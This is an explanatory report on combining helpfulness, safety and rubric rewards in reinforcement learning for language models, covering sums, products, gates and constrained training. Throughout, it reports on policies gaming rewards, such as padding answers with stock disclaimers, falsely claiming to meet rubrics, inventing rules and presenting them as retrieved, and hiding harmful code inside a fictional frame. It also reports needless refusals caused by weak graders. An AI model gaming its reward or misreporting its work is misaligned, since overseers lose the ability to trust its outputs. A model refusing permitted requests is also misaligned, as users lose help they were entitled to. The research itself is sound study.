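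A poor grader mostly caused needless refusals. The team tried four sizes of grader with the same policy, and average accuracy on the 518 labelled responses rose from 43.8% with the smallest to 93.6% with the largest. Over-refusals fell as the graders grew, but the policy's safety stayed about constant, so a developer who tracked only unsafe responses would not have noticed a bad grader. Ranking errors help explain why refusals changed more than safety. With the smallest grader, the total reward put a worse response above the ideal one in 5.2% of comparisons on prompts that called for a hard refusal, but in 32.7% on prompts that deserved an answer. With the largest, these error rates were 0.3% and 1.5%.

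### What a fitted sum leaves open to gaming

The 0.3% error rate was measured on synthetic responses, so it doesn't guarantee that the ranking will hold for responses the policy discovers during reinforcement learning. The synthetic set may also be unusually easy. The team used its own rule grader, among other filters, to confirm that each response had the requested traits, and resampled if it did not. Responses that the grader misclassifies are therefore likely to be rare in the data used to set the weights.

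In the malware example, the policy might produce a response that apologizes, declines, and then has a fictional character recite the code. Suppose it scores 1.8 for helpfulness, and the grader gives 0.9 for refusing, 0.1 for judgmental language and only 0.3 for disallowed content. The total is 1.6, which beats the polite refusal's 1.2. Here the grader is wrong, but malware could outscore the refusal even with a perfect grader. A more thorough piece of malware that scored 4.2 for helpfulness and the same −2.9 on the rules would total 1.3, which also beats the refusal. That would be an aggregation failure, because a large enough helpfulness score can always outweigh a fixed penalty.

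The fitting procedure does little to prevent this, since the loss reaches zero once every lead is one point. The procedure also penalizes large weights, and the team set that penalty as high as it could without raising the error rate. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, presents this restraint as an advantage, since the rules should affect the total no more than necessary so that the learned reward model can still guide matters such as writing style. This is sensible for ordinary training, but it leaves little margin for error on responses unlike the synthetic ones.

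There is no sign that OpenAI's policy exploited the margin. The main automatic evaluation was poorly suited to detecting this because it used the same propositions as the training reward. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the two could be correlated, so the human evaluation and the outside classifier are important checks. On the WildChat prompts, the rule-trained model passed 96.0% of the time when graded with the propositions and 95.2% when graded by Llama Guard 2. The gap was similar for the human-data model, which was not trained on the propositions (99.8% and 98.8%). If the rule-trained model had learned to exploit the propositions, its gap should have been larger.

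But the training was light, with only one pass over the safety prompts, and the paper's stated questions concern safety, over-refusal and the need for human data, not reward hacking. OpenAI says it has used rule-based rewards in its safety training since the launch of GPT-4. This shows that the company finds them practical, but not how well they work under longer optimization.

*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a later design in the same style, in which the policy can look up safety rules with a tool before it answers. The reward adds points for safety and for answering sensitive but permissible prompts, and deducts points for faulty look-ups. In evaluations, models sometimes invented rules and presented them as retrieved. Rather than rely on a deduction to stop this, the designers set the entire reward to zero for any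 response with invented rules.

### Rubrics for every prompt, and policies that gamed them

OpenAI's propositions covered a narrow set of behaviours that are easy to judge. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer, and developers of reasoning models rely heavily on such checks. Medical advice and scientific explanation are harder to check this way, and since 2025 researchers have trained models for them with a separate checklist, or rubric, for each prompt. A language model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. This reward also adds up unlike signals, often without a learned helpfulness score. Training against rubrics typically runs for hundreds of steps, and models have learned to raise their scores without giving better responses.

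*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate problems caused by the grader from problems caused by the rubric. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models then graded the same responses with the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, most commonly giving full credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion.

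A better grader did not fix the rubrics, however. When the panel of three models had the rubric, it preferred the medical model trained with the strong grader to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% went to correctness or to leaving things out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points to a criterion in this study that rewards advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a stock disclaimer satisfies without any thought about safety. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once and describe the link between the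 weighting and the decline as a correlation. A causal link is still plausible, because it is much easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong.

Some remedies address the grader. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), policies learned to claim that their answers met the rubric when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the grader could reward the claim with a high score. The researchers regraded such answers with the grader instructed to quote the supporting text before giving credit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a grader and reliably reproduced reward hacking, which supports the view that grader errors can cause it.

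Another way to reduce gaming of the rubric is to vary it during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step and scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so that their scores stay comparable. Without dropout, a stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model on difficult medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. Late in training, dropping about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout, so the method delayed or softened the gaming but did not end it.

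Two papers from October 2026 change the criteria instead. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises rubrics during training in response to the policy's errors. *MetaRubric* more directly addresses the problem with OpenAI's weights, which the team fitted before seeing what errors the policy would make in training.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding scores together. Under a weighted sum, a medical answer that misses the one decision that matters can make up the lost points with easy advice nobody requested. The researchers measured appropriateness with physicians' criteria that had not been used in training. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it fell from 54.1 before training to 26.0 after training on the sum, while coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1. When they grouped the training criteria, without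 rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, appropriateness recovered to 34.9. Halving the permitted length of answers brought it only to 27.1, and changing the criteria's weights left it at 25.3.

The combining rule caused a good part of the damage in medicine, though grouping the criteria recovered only about a third of the loss. A version with rewritten groups and explicit failure conditions reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model. Its reward still added up the groups, so extra material still raised the score. In science, grouping the original criteria helped much less. In writing, the plain weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the researchers could not establish why.

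## Sum, minimum, product or gate: what each combining rule pays for

As with the medical criteria, a developer who picks a combining rule for helpfulness and safety rewards is also deciding which failures to tolerate.

Suppose a user asks how to open a lock without its key, which either a locksmith or a burglar might ask. The table gives invented helpfulness and safety scores, from 0 to 1, for four possible responses. The last column applies a gate, a rule that counts one score only if another meets a threshold. Here, the reward is the helpfulness score if the safety score is at least 0.8, and 0 otherwise.

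| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Minimum | Product | Gate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Safe partial help | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.7 |
| Full but harmful help | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Mediocre answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

All four rules rank safe partial help first, so the choice between them matters most when that response is unavailable, which may happen because the policy hasn't discovered it yet or because it doesn't exist for that request. The sum, minimum and product then tie the refusal with the harmful answer, because swapping a response's two scores doesn't change the result. The sum ranks the mediocre answer below both, while the minimum and product rank it above them. Only the gate gives refusal a higher reward than dangerous compliance.

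Whether the mediocre answer should get the highest reward depends on the request. Vague advice might be a fair compromise for the lock, but a half-safe answer about a nerve agent is far worse than a refusal, and in that case both the minimum and the product would train the policy in the wrong direction.

### Outbidding under a sum

No choice of weights gives the mediocre answer the highest sum. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on safety, the mediocre answer always scores 0.5, while the refusal scores $1-0.9w$ and the harmful answer scores $0.1+0.9w$. At least one of those two scores is 0.55 or more for any $w$. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design drug molecules, describes how averaging the scores for competing properties similarly tends to produce molecules that excel at the easier property and fail badly on another.

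A sum also doesn't show which rewards produced it. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics problems with equal weights for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. A correct but badly formatted answer could earn the same total as a wrong but well-formatted one. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because most answers were now short, correctly formatted and wrong, which earned two of the three points.

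The incentive can be visible before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's medical answers and recorded how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. When the criteria were grouped, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

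With the minimum, a high score on one reward can't make up for a low score on the other, because only the lower score counts. But the higher score can then drop to the level of the lower one without changing the reward. Safe partial help scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, so its safety score could fall to 0.7 and the reward would stay the same. The minimum also requires both scores to use the same scale, and a grader's mistake on the lower score directly changes the reward. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, saw the minimum collapse in several training runs.

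The sum, product and minimum are closer relatives than they look. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) uses a family of averages, the generalized p-mean, which for $N$ positive scores is

$$M_p(x_1,\dots,x_N) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average, which ranks responses the same way the sum does. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean (the $N$th root of the product), and as $p$ goes to minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. Lowering $p$ therefore gives the lowest score more influence. In the lock example, the mediocre answer scores higher than the two extreme ones once $p$ drops below about 0.78.

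### Making a sum behave like "and"

The scores in the lock example lie between 0 and 1, but a reward model's raw scores have no natural zero, so multiplying them makes little sense. Two terrible scores of −3 would give a product of 9. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) converts raw scores so that adding them has the effect of multiplying probabilities.

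They call a response "good" on some property if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. A reward model trained on comparisons already estimates the probability of this, which is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference response's score. Any constant that the reward model adds to every score for a prompt cancels out. The new reward is the logarithm of that probability:

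$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The logarithm follows from the KL penalty. If training maximizes $u$ minus a KL penalty with a weight of 1, the ideal result is a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)}$$

Wang and colleagues wanted the policy to produce each response in proportion to the starting model's probability of producing it, multiplied by the probability that the response is good. That requires $e^u$ to equal the probability that the response is good, so $u$ must be the logarithm of that probability.

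This transformation shrinks gains at high scores. Raising a response from three points below the reference to two points below adds 0.92 to the reward, while raising it from two points above to three points above adds only 0.08. In an example from the paper, one response has a 99% chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9% chance. Training on raw scores would make the second response about 10 times as likely relative to the first, compared with 1.01 times for the transformed scores. A reward model probably can't rank two such responses reliably, so training on raw scores strongly rewards the policy for fitting noise.

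For several properties, the combined reward is the sum of the transformed scores. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the underlying numbers, so the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on every property, and in this sense it acts as a logical AND. If the scores in the lock example were these probabilities, the transformed sum would rank the four responses in the same order as the product does.

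In another of the paper's examples, a balanced response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, while a lopsided one has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total. But the balanced response has an 81% chance of being good on both, against about 45% for the lopsided one, so the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

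The multiplication is valid only if the judgements are independent for a given prompt and response. That assumption is reasonable for two people judging different things, but less so for two reward models, which may both give higher scores to long answers.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. They trained two reward models with 220 million parameters each, then used PPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For comparison, they tried weighted sums of the raw scores with nine weights and reported the best. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median response on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

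The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum, both under PPO and when the researchers picked the best of up to 191 sampled responses. It helped even when the policy had barely moved from the starting model. Wang and colleagues attribute this early gain to the AND effect, because there had been little opportunity for reward hacking by then. Further from the starting model, the weighted sum's performance got worse and the gap grew. The policies that used the transformed sum also had more balanced scores.

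In separate runs on a single reward, the transformation reduced two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Both parts of the formula were necessary, since subtracting the reference score alone made no difference and applying the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt made results worse.

The measure of success suited the method because it required a response to be good on both properties, which the transformed sum rewards. The larger reward model was also trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones, so it could have missed errors it shared with them. Even so, the comparison tested nine weights, which makes it fairly strong evidence that reweighting a raw sum is not enough.

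Extra helpfulness can still compensate for harm. Below the reference the transformation is almost a straight line, so when a response is poor on both properties, a point of helpfulness makes up for roughly a point of harmlessness. Above the reference, extra helpfulness can only raise its own term toward zero. The references therefore control much of the tradeoff that the weights would otherwise set. If a developer sets a very high reference for helpfulness, a bluntly unhelpful refusal can score lower than a moderately harmful answer.

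### A steeper penalty for low scores

A different transformation comes from economics. The Inada conditions describe how satisfaction from a good such as bread should behave: each extra slice adds something, but less than the one before. The first slice is worth an enormous amount to a starving person, and another slice is worth almost nothing to someone with a bakery. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, applied the idea to reward scores. Their transformation has a threshold $\tau$, a slope $k$ for scores below it and a setting for how quickly gains shrink above it. In the version that worked best, the part above the threshold is a logarithm:

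$$T(r) = \begin{cases} \ln(r-\tau+1) & \text{if } r > \tau \\ k\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

With the chosen values, $\tau=0$ and $k=2$, a score of −3 becomes −6 and a score of 3 becomes 1.39. The function only partly follows the Inada conditions, because it is a straight line below the threshold and so never gives a gain infinite value.

The researchers transformed the harmlessness score and added it to the unchanged helpfulness score. They trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on this sum and used a language model to compare it with one trained on the sum of the untransformed scores. On harmlessness, the new model won about 34% of all comparisons, lost about 11% and tied the rest, so it won 75% of those that had a winner. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is practically even.

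Most of the benefit may have come from the doubled penalty. Without the logarithm, the model still won 65% of decided comparisons on harmlessness, and its helpfulness figure rose to 60%. With the logarithm but no doubled penalty, the helpfulness figure fell to 7% because the model learned to evade questions. That result is hard to explain from the formula, which in this version gives harmlessness less influence than the plain sum does.

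Run-to-run noise is a likely cause. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed the helpfulness score instead, the helpfulness win rate on their validation data was 45% with a threshold of −5, 13% at −3 and 62% at 0. They acknowledge some sensitivity to these settings. The experiment supports penalizing low scores more heavily, but it is weak evidence for this particular curve.

The doubled penalty also lets a high helpfulness score make up for low harmlessness, though the score has to be higher than before. A response two points below the harmlessness threshold now loses four points instead of two.

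### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI chose a product for the safety training of GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward for a response as

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is a helpfulness score and $s$ a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy gets $s=1$, a severe violation gets 0, and borderline or minor violations fall in between. No amount of helpfulness can make a severe violation pay.

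The design was meant to address a weakness of refusal training, which teaches a model to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained this way, fully answered a neutrally worded request for technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same details. Requests like the first are "dual-use", meaning they could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. Scoring the response instead of the request lets a model give general information while withholding dangerous detail.

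The product alone would have been a poor choice because, in the lock example, it gives 0.10 to the refusal and 0.25 to the mediocre answer, which is the wrong order for a truly dangerous request. OpenAI avoided much of this problem by widening the definition of helpfulness to include not only doing what the user asked but also helping indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. A refusal of that kind might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, giving a product of 0.6, well above the mediocre answer's 0.25.

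Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI fine-tuned the model on examples of direct answers, safe partial answers, and refusals that redirect the user. As a result, the model presumably produced enough safe and useful responses for the reward to reinforce.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models that were meant to differ only in their safety training, one with refusals and the other with safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a reasoning model grade the responses. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit activity. Among responses graded safe, its responses to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, and those to the other two types scored slightly higher. Its unsafe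 responses tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it was as safe as the refusal-trained model and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

Some of the gain in helpfulness was almost guaranteed, because the grading scale rewarded much the same thing as the training did. It gave a bare refusal 1 point and a response with useful alternatives 3. OpenAI therefore also asked people outside the company to compare responses to 2,000 prompts, without showing them its content policy. These reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

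The differences between GPT-5 and o3 were larger. GPT-5's reasoning version was 9 percentage points safer on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. Of its unsafe responses to the biology prompts, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. But GPT-5 was also a newer and more capable model, so the controlled pair is better evidence of the training method's effect.

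The results are good evidence for the combined changes, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the multiplication. The fine-tuning examples and the definition of helpfulness changed along with the combining rule, and OpenAI published no version trained on $h+s$.

The product also favours some unsafe responses over safe ones. A fully safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, while a fully helpful one with a safety score of 0.65 gets 0.65. A mild violation raises the reward whenever it increases helpfulness by a larger factor than it reduces safety. Whether this matters depends on how quickly the safety score drops as a violation gets worse.

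The product rule also barely rewards improvement in one score when the other is near zero. If helpfulness is 0.05, raising safety from 0.2 to 1.0 adds only 0.04 to the reward. If every response to a prompt has a safety score of zero, they all earn zero, and the training algorithm gets no signal about which was closest to acceptable.

The problem gets worse with more factors. Suppose a rubric has five yes-or-no criteria that must all hold, and the policy meets each of them half the time, independently. Learning to meet one criterion reliably raises the reward only when the other four also hold, about 6% of the time. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested merging a whole medical rubric into one unit that required every criterion to hold. In about two thirds of the groups of responses sampled during training, every response then received the same reward. Appropriateness was as good as with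 several smaller units, but coverage of the rubric was slightly lower (33.5 against 35.0).

A common fix is to keep every factor above zero. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ordering lists of recommended items, combines its objectives with a weighted geometric mean but first applies a small positive floor to each score. One very low score then lowers the reward, but differences between the other scores still affect it. The floor has to stay small because a higher one reduces the penalty for a failure.

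### Gates, and what collects just above them

A gate can stop high scores elsewhere from making up for a failed check, which a product of scores would allow. *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains models that answer questions by searching the web, gives every unsafe answer the same negative reward and rewards safe ones according to their helpfulness. To counter reward hacking, *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by the results of several yes-or-no checks, so failing any one of them makes the reward zero.

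Gates also work for signals other than safety. Li and colleagues trained models on mathematics with a main reward for correct answers, $R_P$, and an extra reward for short ones, $R_A$, each either 0 or 1. Their gated reward was

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1$, a wrong answer earns 0 at any length, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct one earns 1. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on this reward solved 58.1% of test problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 22.0% after training on the plain average of the two signals. Training on correctness alone gave 63.4%, so rewarding brevity still reduced the share of problems solved, but it made responses 44% shorter.

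*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, reports a similar success. Rewards for desirable behaviours had led to hacking, which stopped once the model could earn them only by answering correctly. The gate worked because the measure of correctness gave partial credit, so a reasonable share of attempts passed. On a task where almost every attempt fails, the model rarely receives the gated rewards and learns almost nothing from them. The suggested remedies are to fine-tune the model on examples first, give partial credit, or begin with easier tasks.

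The other difficulty, which Llama 2's threshold also had, is that safety above the threshold adds nothing to the reward. In the lock example, safe partial help received a reward of 0.7 with a safety score of 0.9. If adding detail raised helpfulness to 0.85 and lowered safety to 0.81, the reward would rise to 0.85. One more detail might lower safety to 0.79 and the reward to zero. Training therefore pushes the safety scores of safe responses down towards the threshold whenever helpfulness and safety conflict.

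*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a precise version of this incentive for limits on a policy's average cost. If every policy with the highest possible reward would break the limit, then the best permitted policy has an average cost exactly at the limit. If its cost were lower, mixing in a small amount of one of those highest-reward policies would increase the reward and still stay within the limit. A gate on individual responses is a different kind of constraint, but it also gives no reward for unused safety margin.

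Crowding just above the threshold would be harmless if the safety score were exact. But if the grader is often wrong by 0.05, many responses scored at 0.81 should have scored below 0.8, and training rewards the policy for finding the ones the grader overrates. A developer can set the threshold higher than necessary or keep giving a small reward for safety above it, though the second option makes the combined reward partly a sum again.

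The exact wording of a gate matters too. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) divides criteria into essential and additional ones and sets the reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two. A response that partly meets one essential criterion and fully meets the rest still passes, and it can make up the lost points on the additional criteria.

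## Thresholds on each signal: constrained training

Constrained reinforcement learning also uses thresholds, but it usually applies them to the policy's average score, whereas a gate tests each response. The developer picks one quantity to maximize, such as helpfulness, and sets thresholds for the others. Training usually enforces these thresholds by adjusting a weight, searching for a value that meets them, so the developer doesn't have to guess how many points of helpfulness should make up for a point of harm.

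A threshold can be a target or a safety limit. A target stops training from pushing a signal so far that it no longer tracks quality. Missing it slightly, in either direction, makes responses slightly worse. A safety limit is the maximum level of harm allowed from the policy. Exceeding it exposes people to more harm than the developer was willing to accept, but staying well below it is fine unless that makes the model less useful.

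### How a multiplier enforces a threshold

Suppose one model gives each response a helpfulness score $r(x,y)$ and another gives it a cost $c(x,y)$ that rises with harm. The developer wants the highest average helpfulness that keeps the average cost at or below a limit $\tau$. The usual method combines both aims in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - \tau\big)$$

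Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's responses, and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier, a weight that can't go below zero. Training alternates between two updates. It changes the policy to raise $L$, which amounts to using $r - \lambda c$ as the reward. It then changes the multiplier according to the average cost $\bar{c}_k$ of the latest batch of responses:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha(\bar{c}_k - \tau)\big)$$

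The multiplier rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once the cost is under it. The step size $\alpha$ controls how fast the multiplier changes.

For example, suppose the limit is 0, the step size is 0.1 and the multiplier starts at 0.9. A user asks for something dangerous. The harmful answer has a helpfulness score of 4 and a cost of 2, and the refusal has a helpfulness score of 1 and a cost of −1.

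| Step | Multiplier | Reward for harmful answer | Reward for refusal | Average cost of batch | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.90 | 2.0 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.80 | 2.10 | −0.5 | 1.05 |

In the first step the harmful answer earns more than the refusal, but the batch is over the limit, so the multiplier rises by 0.2. The refusal now earns more, the policy shifts towards it, and the average cost drops below the limit. The multiplier then falls by 0.05. If the average cost stayed at −0.5, two more steps would bring the multiplier down to 0.95, and the harmful answer would earn more again. Ideally these swings get smaller until the multiplier settles.

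At each step, the policy trains on a weighted sum, so a harmful answer can still get a higher total than a refusal if its helpfulness score is high enough. The multiplier rises only if enough such answers push the average over the limit.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, analyze the multiplier in an idealized case, with a KL penalty and a policy that can take any form. The problem then reduces to finding one number. If the limit makes a difference, the best multiplier is the one at which the average cost equals the limit. Raising the multiplier never raises the average cost, so a simple search can find it. The researchers estimated it from a small set of prompts and used $r - \lambda c$ only to choose among the language model's responses, without changing the model itself. In this idealized case, a developer who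 already knew the right weight could fix it from the start and get the same policy. The multiplier's main advantage over a fixed weight is that the developer doesn't need to know the right weight in advance.

### Targets: holding each signal at its proxy point

Gao and colleagues had studied overoptimization against a single reward model. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for the point where it begins when a reward has two parts. They call this the proxy point, the value beyond which raising a signal lowers true quality, and propose using proxy points as targets.

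They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The model read part of a conversation and wrote the next utterance. One reward signal was METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches what the person said next, with some credit for synonyms. The other was an intent score, which was 1 if a classifier judged that the utterance had the same purpose as the human one, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

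The researchers used the average of six other automatic metrics as the measure of true quality. Three measured overlap with the human utterance, and three measured the variety of the text. The researchers chose these metrics because their average would fall when either reward signal went too high. The experiment can therefore test a remedy for overoptimization, but it gives no evidence of how common the problem is.

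Moskovitz and colleagues found the separate proxy points by training policies on one signal at a time without a KL penalty, with five runs for each signal. Quality rose and then fell in both cases. They also fitted a surface to the measurements from all ten runs to predict quality from the two scores together. Its highest point, at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR, differed from the pair of separate proxy points. The signals are correlated, so raising one tends to move the other. None of the ten runs had reached this joint point.

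The next step was to compare several ways of using the targets with ordinary PPO.

| Method | What it maximizes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Fixed weighted sum of both signals | Stay near the starting model |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of both signals to their targets, with fixed weights | None |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Each signal at or above its target |
| All-PPO | Fixed weighted sum of both signals | Each signal at or below its target, and stay near the starting model |
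| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Each signal equal to its target |

Two of the methods, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, reverse the usual arrangement by treating the reward signals as requirements and otherwise trying to change the model as little as possible. They produced the best quality, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The comparison was reasonably fair because the researchers chose the fixed weights for PPO and PPO-SAT from ten trial runs each, the same number they needed to find the proxy points.

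The two best methods, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, differ in how they treat a signal that has passed its target. μ-PPO gives the signal little or no weight, but the signal can keep rising as a side effect of other training, and the intent score drifted past its proxy point. In ξ-PPO, the multiplier can become negative, which penalizes the signal and brings it back down. All-PPO kept both signals below their targets but did worse. Its objective rewards raising the same scores that its constraints hold down, and its multipliers swung widely.

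Quality depended on the exact targets. When Moskovitz and colleagues set them 10% lower, quality improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. With targets 10% higher, ξ-PPO pushed the signals past the point where they were useful, and quality suffered. Targets set at the joint proxy points also worked better than targets set at the separate ones. A developer who measures each reward model's proxy point alone could therefore choose the wrong targets for the combination.

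Fixed weights that work for a short training run may also lead to overoptimization in a long one. To test this, the researchers did three runs each of PPO and ξ-PPO at three times the normal length. Quality was more stable under ξ-PPO, but not dependably so. One of its three runs became unstable at about twice the normal length, when its METEOR score fell below the target and its quality dropped.

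Finding the targets had taken ten runs, so the researchers also tried to find them during a single run. They used the Nelder–Mead algorithm, which keeps a small set of candidate targets (three pairs when there are two signals) and repeatedly replaces the worst. ξ-PPO trains towards a pair, the researchers measure the resulting quality, and the algorithm proposes a new pair. A run of 256,000 steps reached strong quality, while ten trial runs and a final one took about 1.4 million steps. Some searches settled on a pair that was better than nearby pairs but not the best overall. The range of achievable targets was also small, and the search began near the untrained model's scores, so one of the first guesses had a fair chance of being good.

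The search also beat PPO with three signals, in about a third of the total training steps. However, the third signal was BLEU, another measure of overlap with the human text and one of the six metrics in the quality score. The paper mentions no change to that score for this test. If the score stayed the same, it included one of the reward signals that were meant to approximate it, which makes the result less convincing.

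The published samples show how far the quality score was from human judgement. In one conversation, a speaker says they were rejected by New York University, and the reply in the original transcript was that the other person was sorry to hear it. None of the six trained models expressed sympathy. The ordinary PPO model asked "What were you trying to hide" (quality score 0.62), and the ξ-PPO model asked "What did you do?" (0.65). That difference might mean very little to a reader.

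The evidence for targets is promising but narrow, because it comes from a small model and mostly from two signals, neither of which measured safety. All the methods also need some measurements of true quality to locate the proxy points. A few may be enough, since the fitted surface kept its basic shape when the researchers cut the measurements from 20 per run to 5. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model, as a baseline for its own technique, and located the proxy point with a gold reward model. A developer working on a real assistant has no gold model and would have to pay people to rate responses during training.

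### Safe RLHF: a separate cost model and a limit on harm

Safety limits have been tested more often on chat models. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trained separate models to score helpfulness and harm, then maximized helpfulness while limiting the average harm score.

The separation between helpfulness and safety began with the data labelling. Crowdworkers first marked each response as safe or harmful, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violations and self-harm. They then ranked responses to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed more often on these separate questions (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than when asked for a single overall preference (61.7%).

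A limit needs a meaningful zero, which the pairwise loss alone does not provide. The cost model's loss therefore has three terms, much like the one Meta used for Llama 2's safety model:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_a) - C(x,y_b)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_a\,C(x,y_a)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_b\,C(x,y_b)\big)$$

Here $y_a$ is the more harmful response of the pair, and $s$ is +1 for a response marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. The first term trains the model to rank responses by harm. The other two push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of safe ones below it. When Dai and colleagues left those two terms out, the model's scores separated safe from harmful responses with 55.4% accuracy, barely better than guessing. With them, the first cost model reached 95.6%, and it also ranked pairs more accurately.

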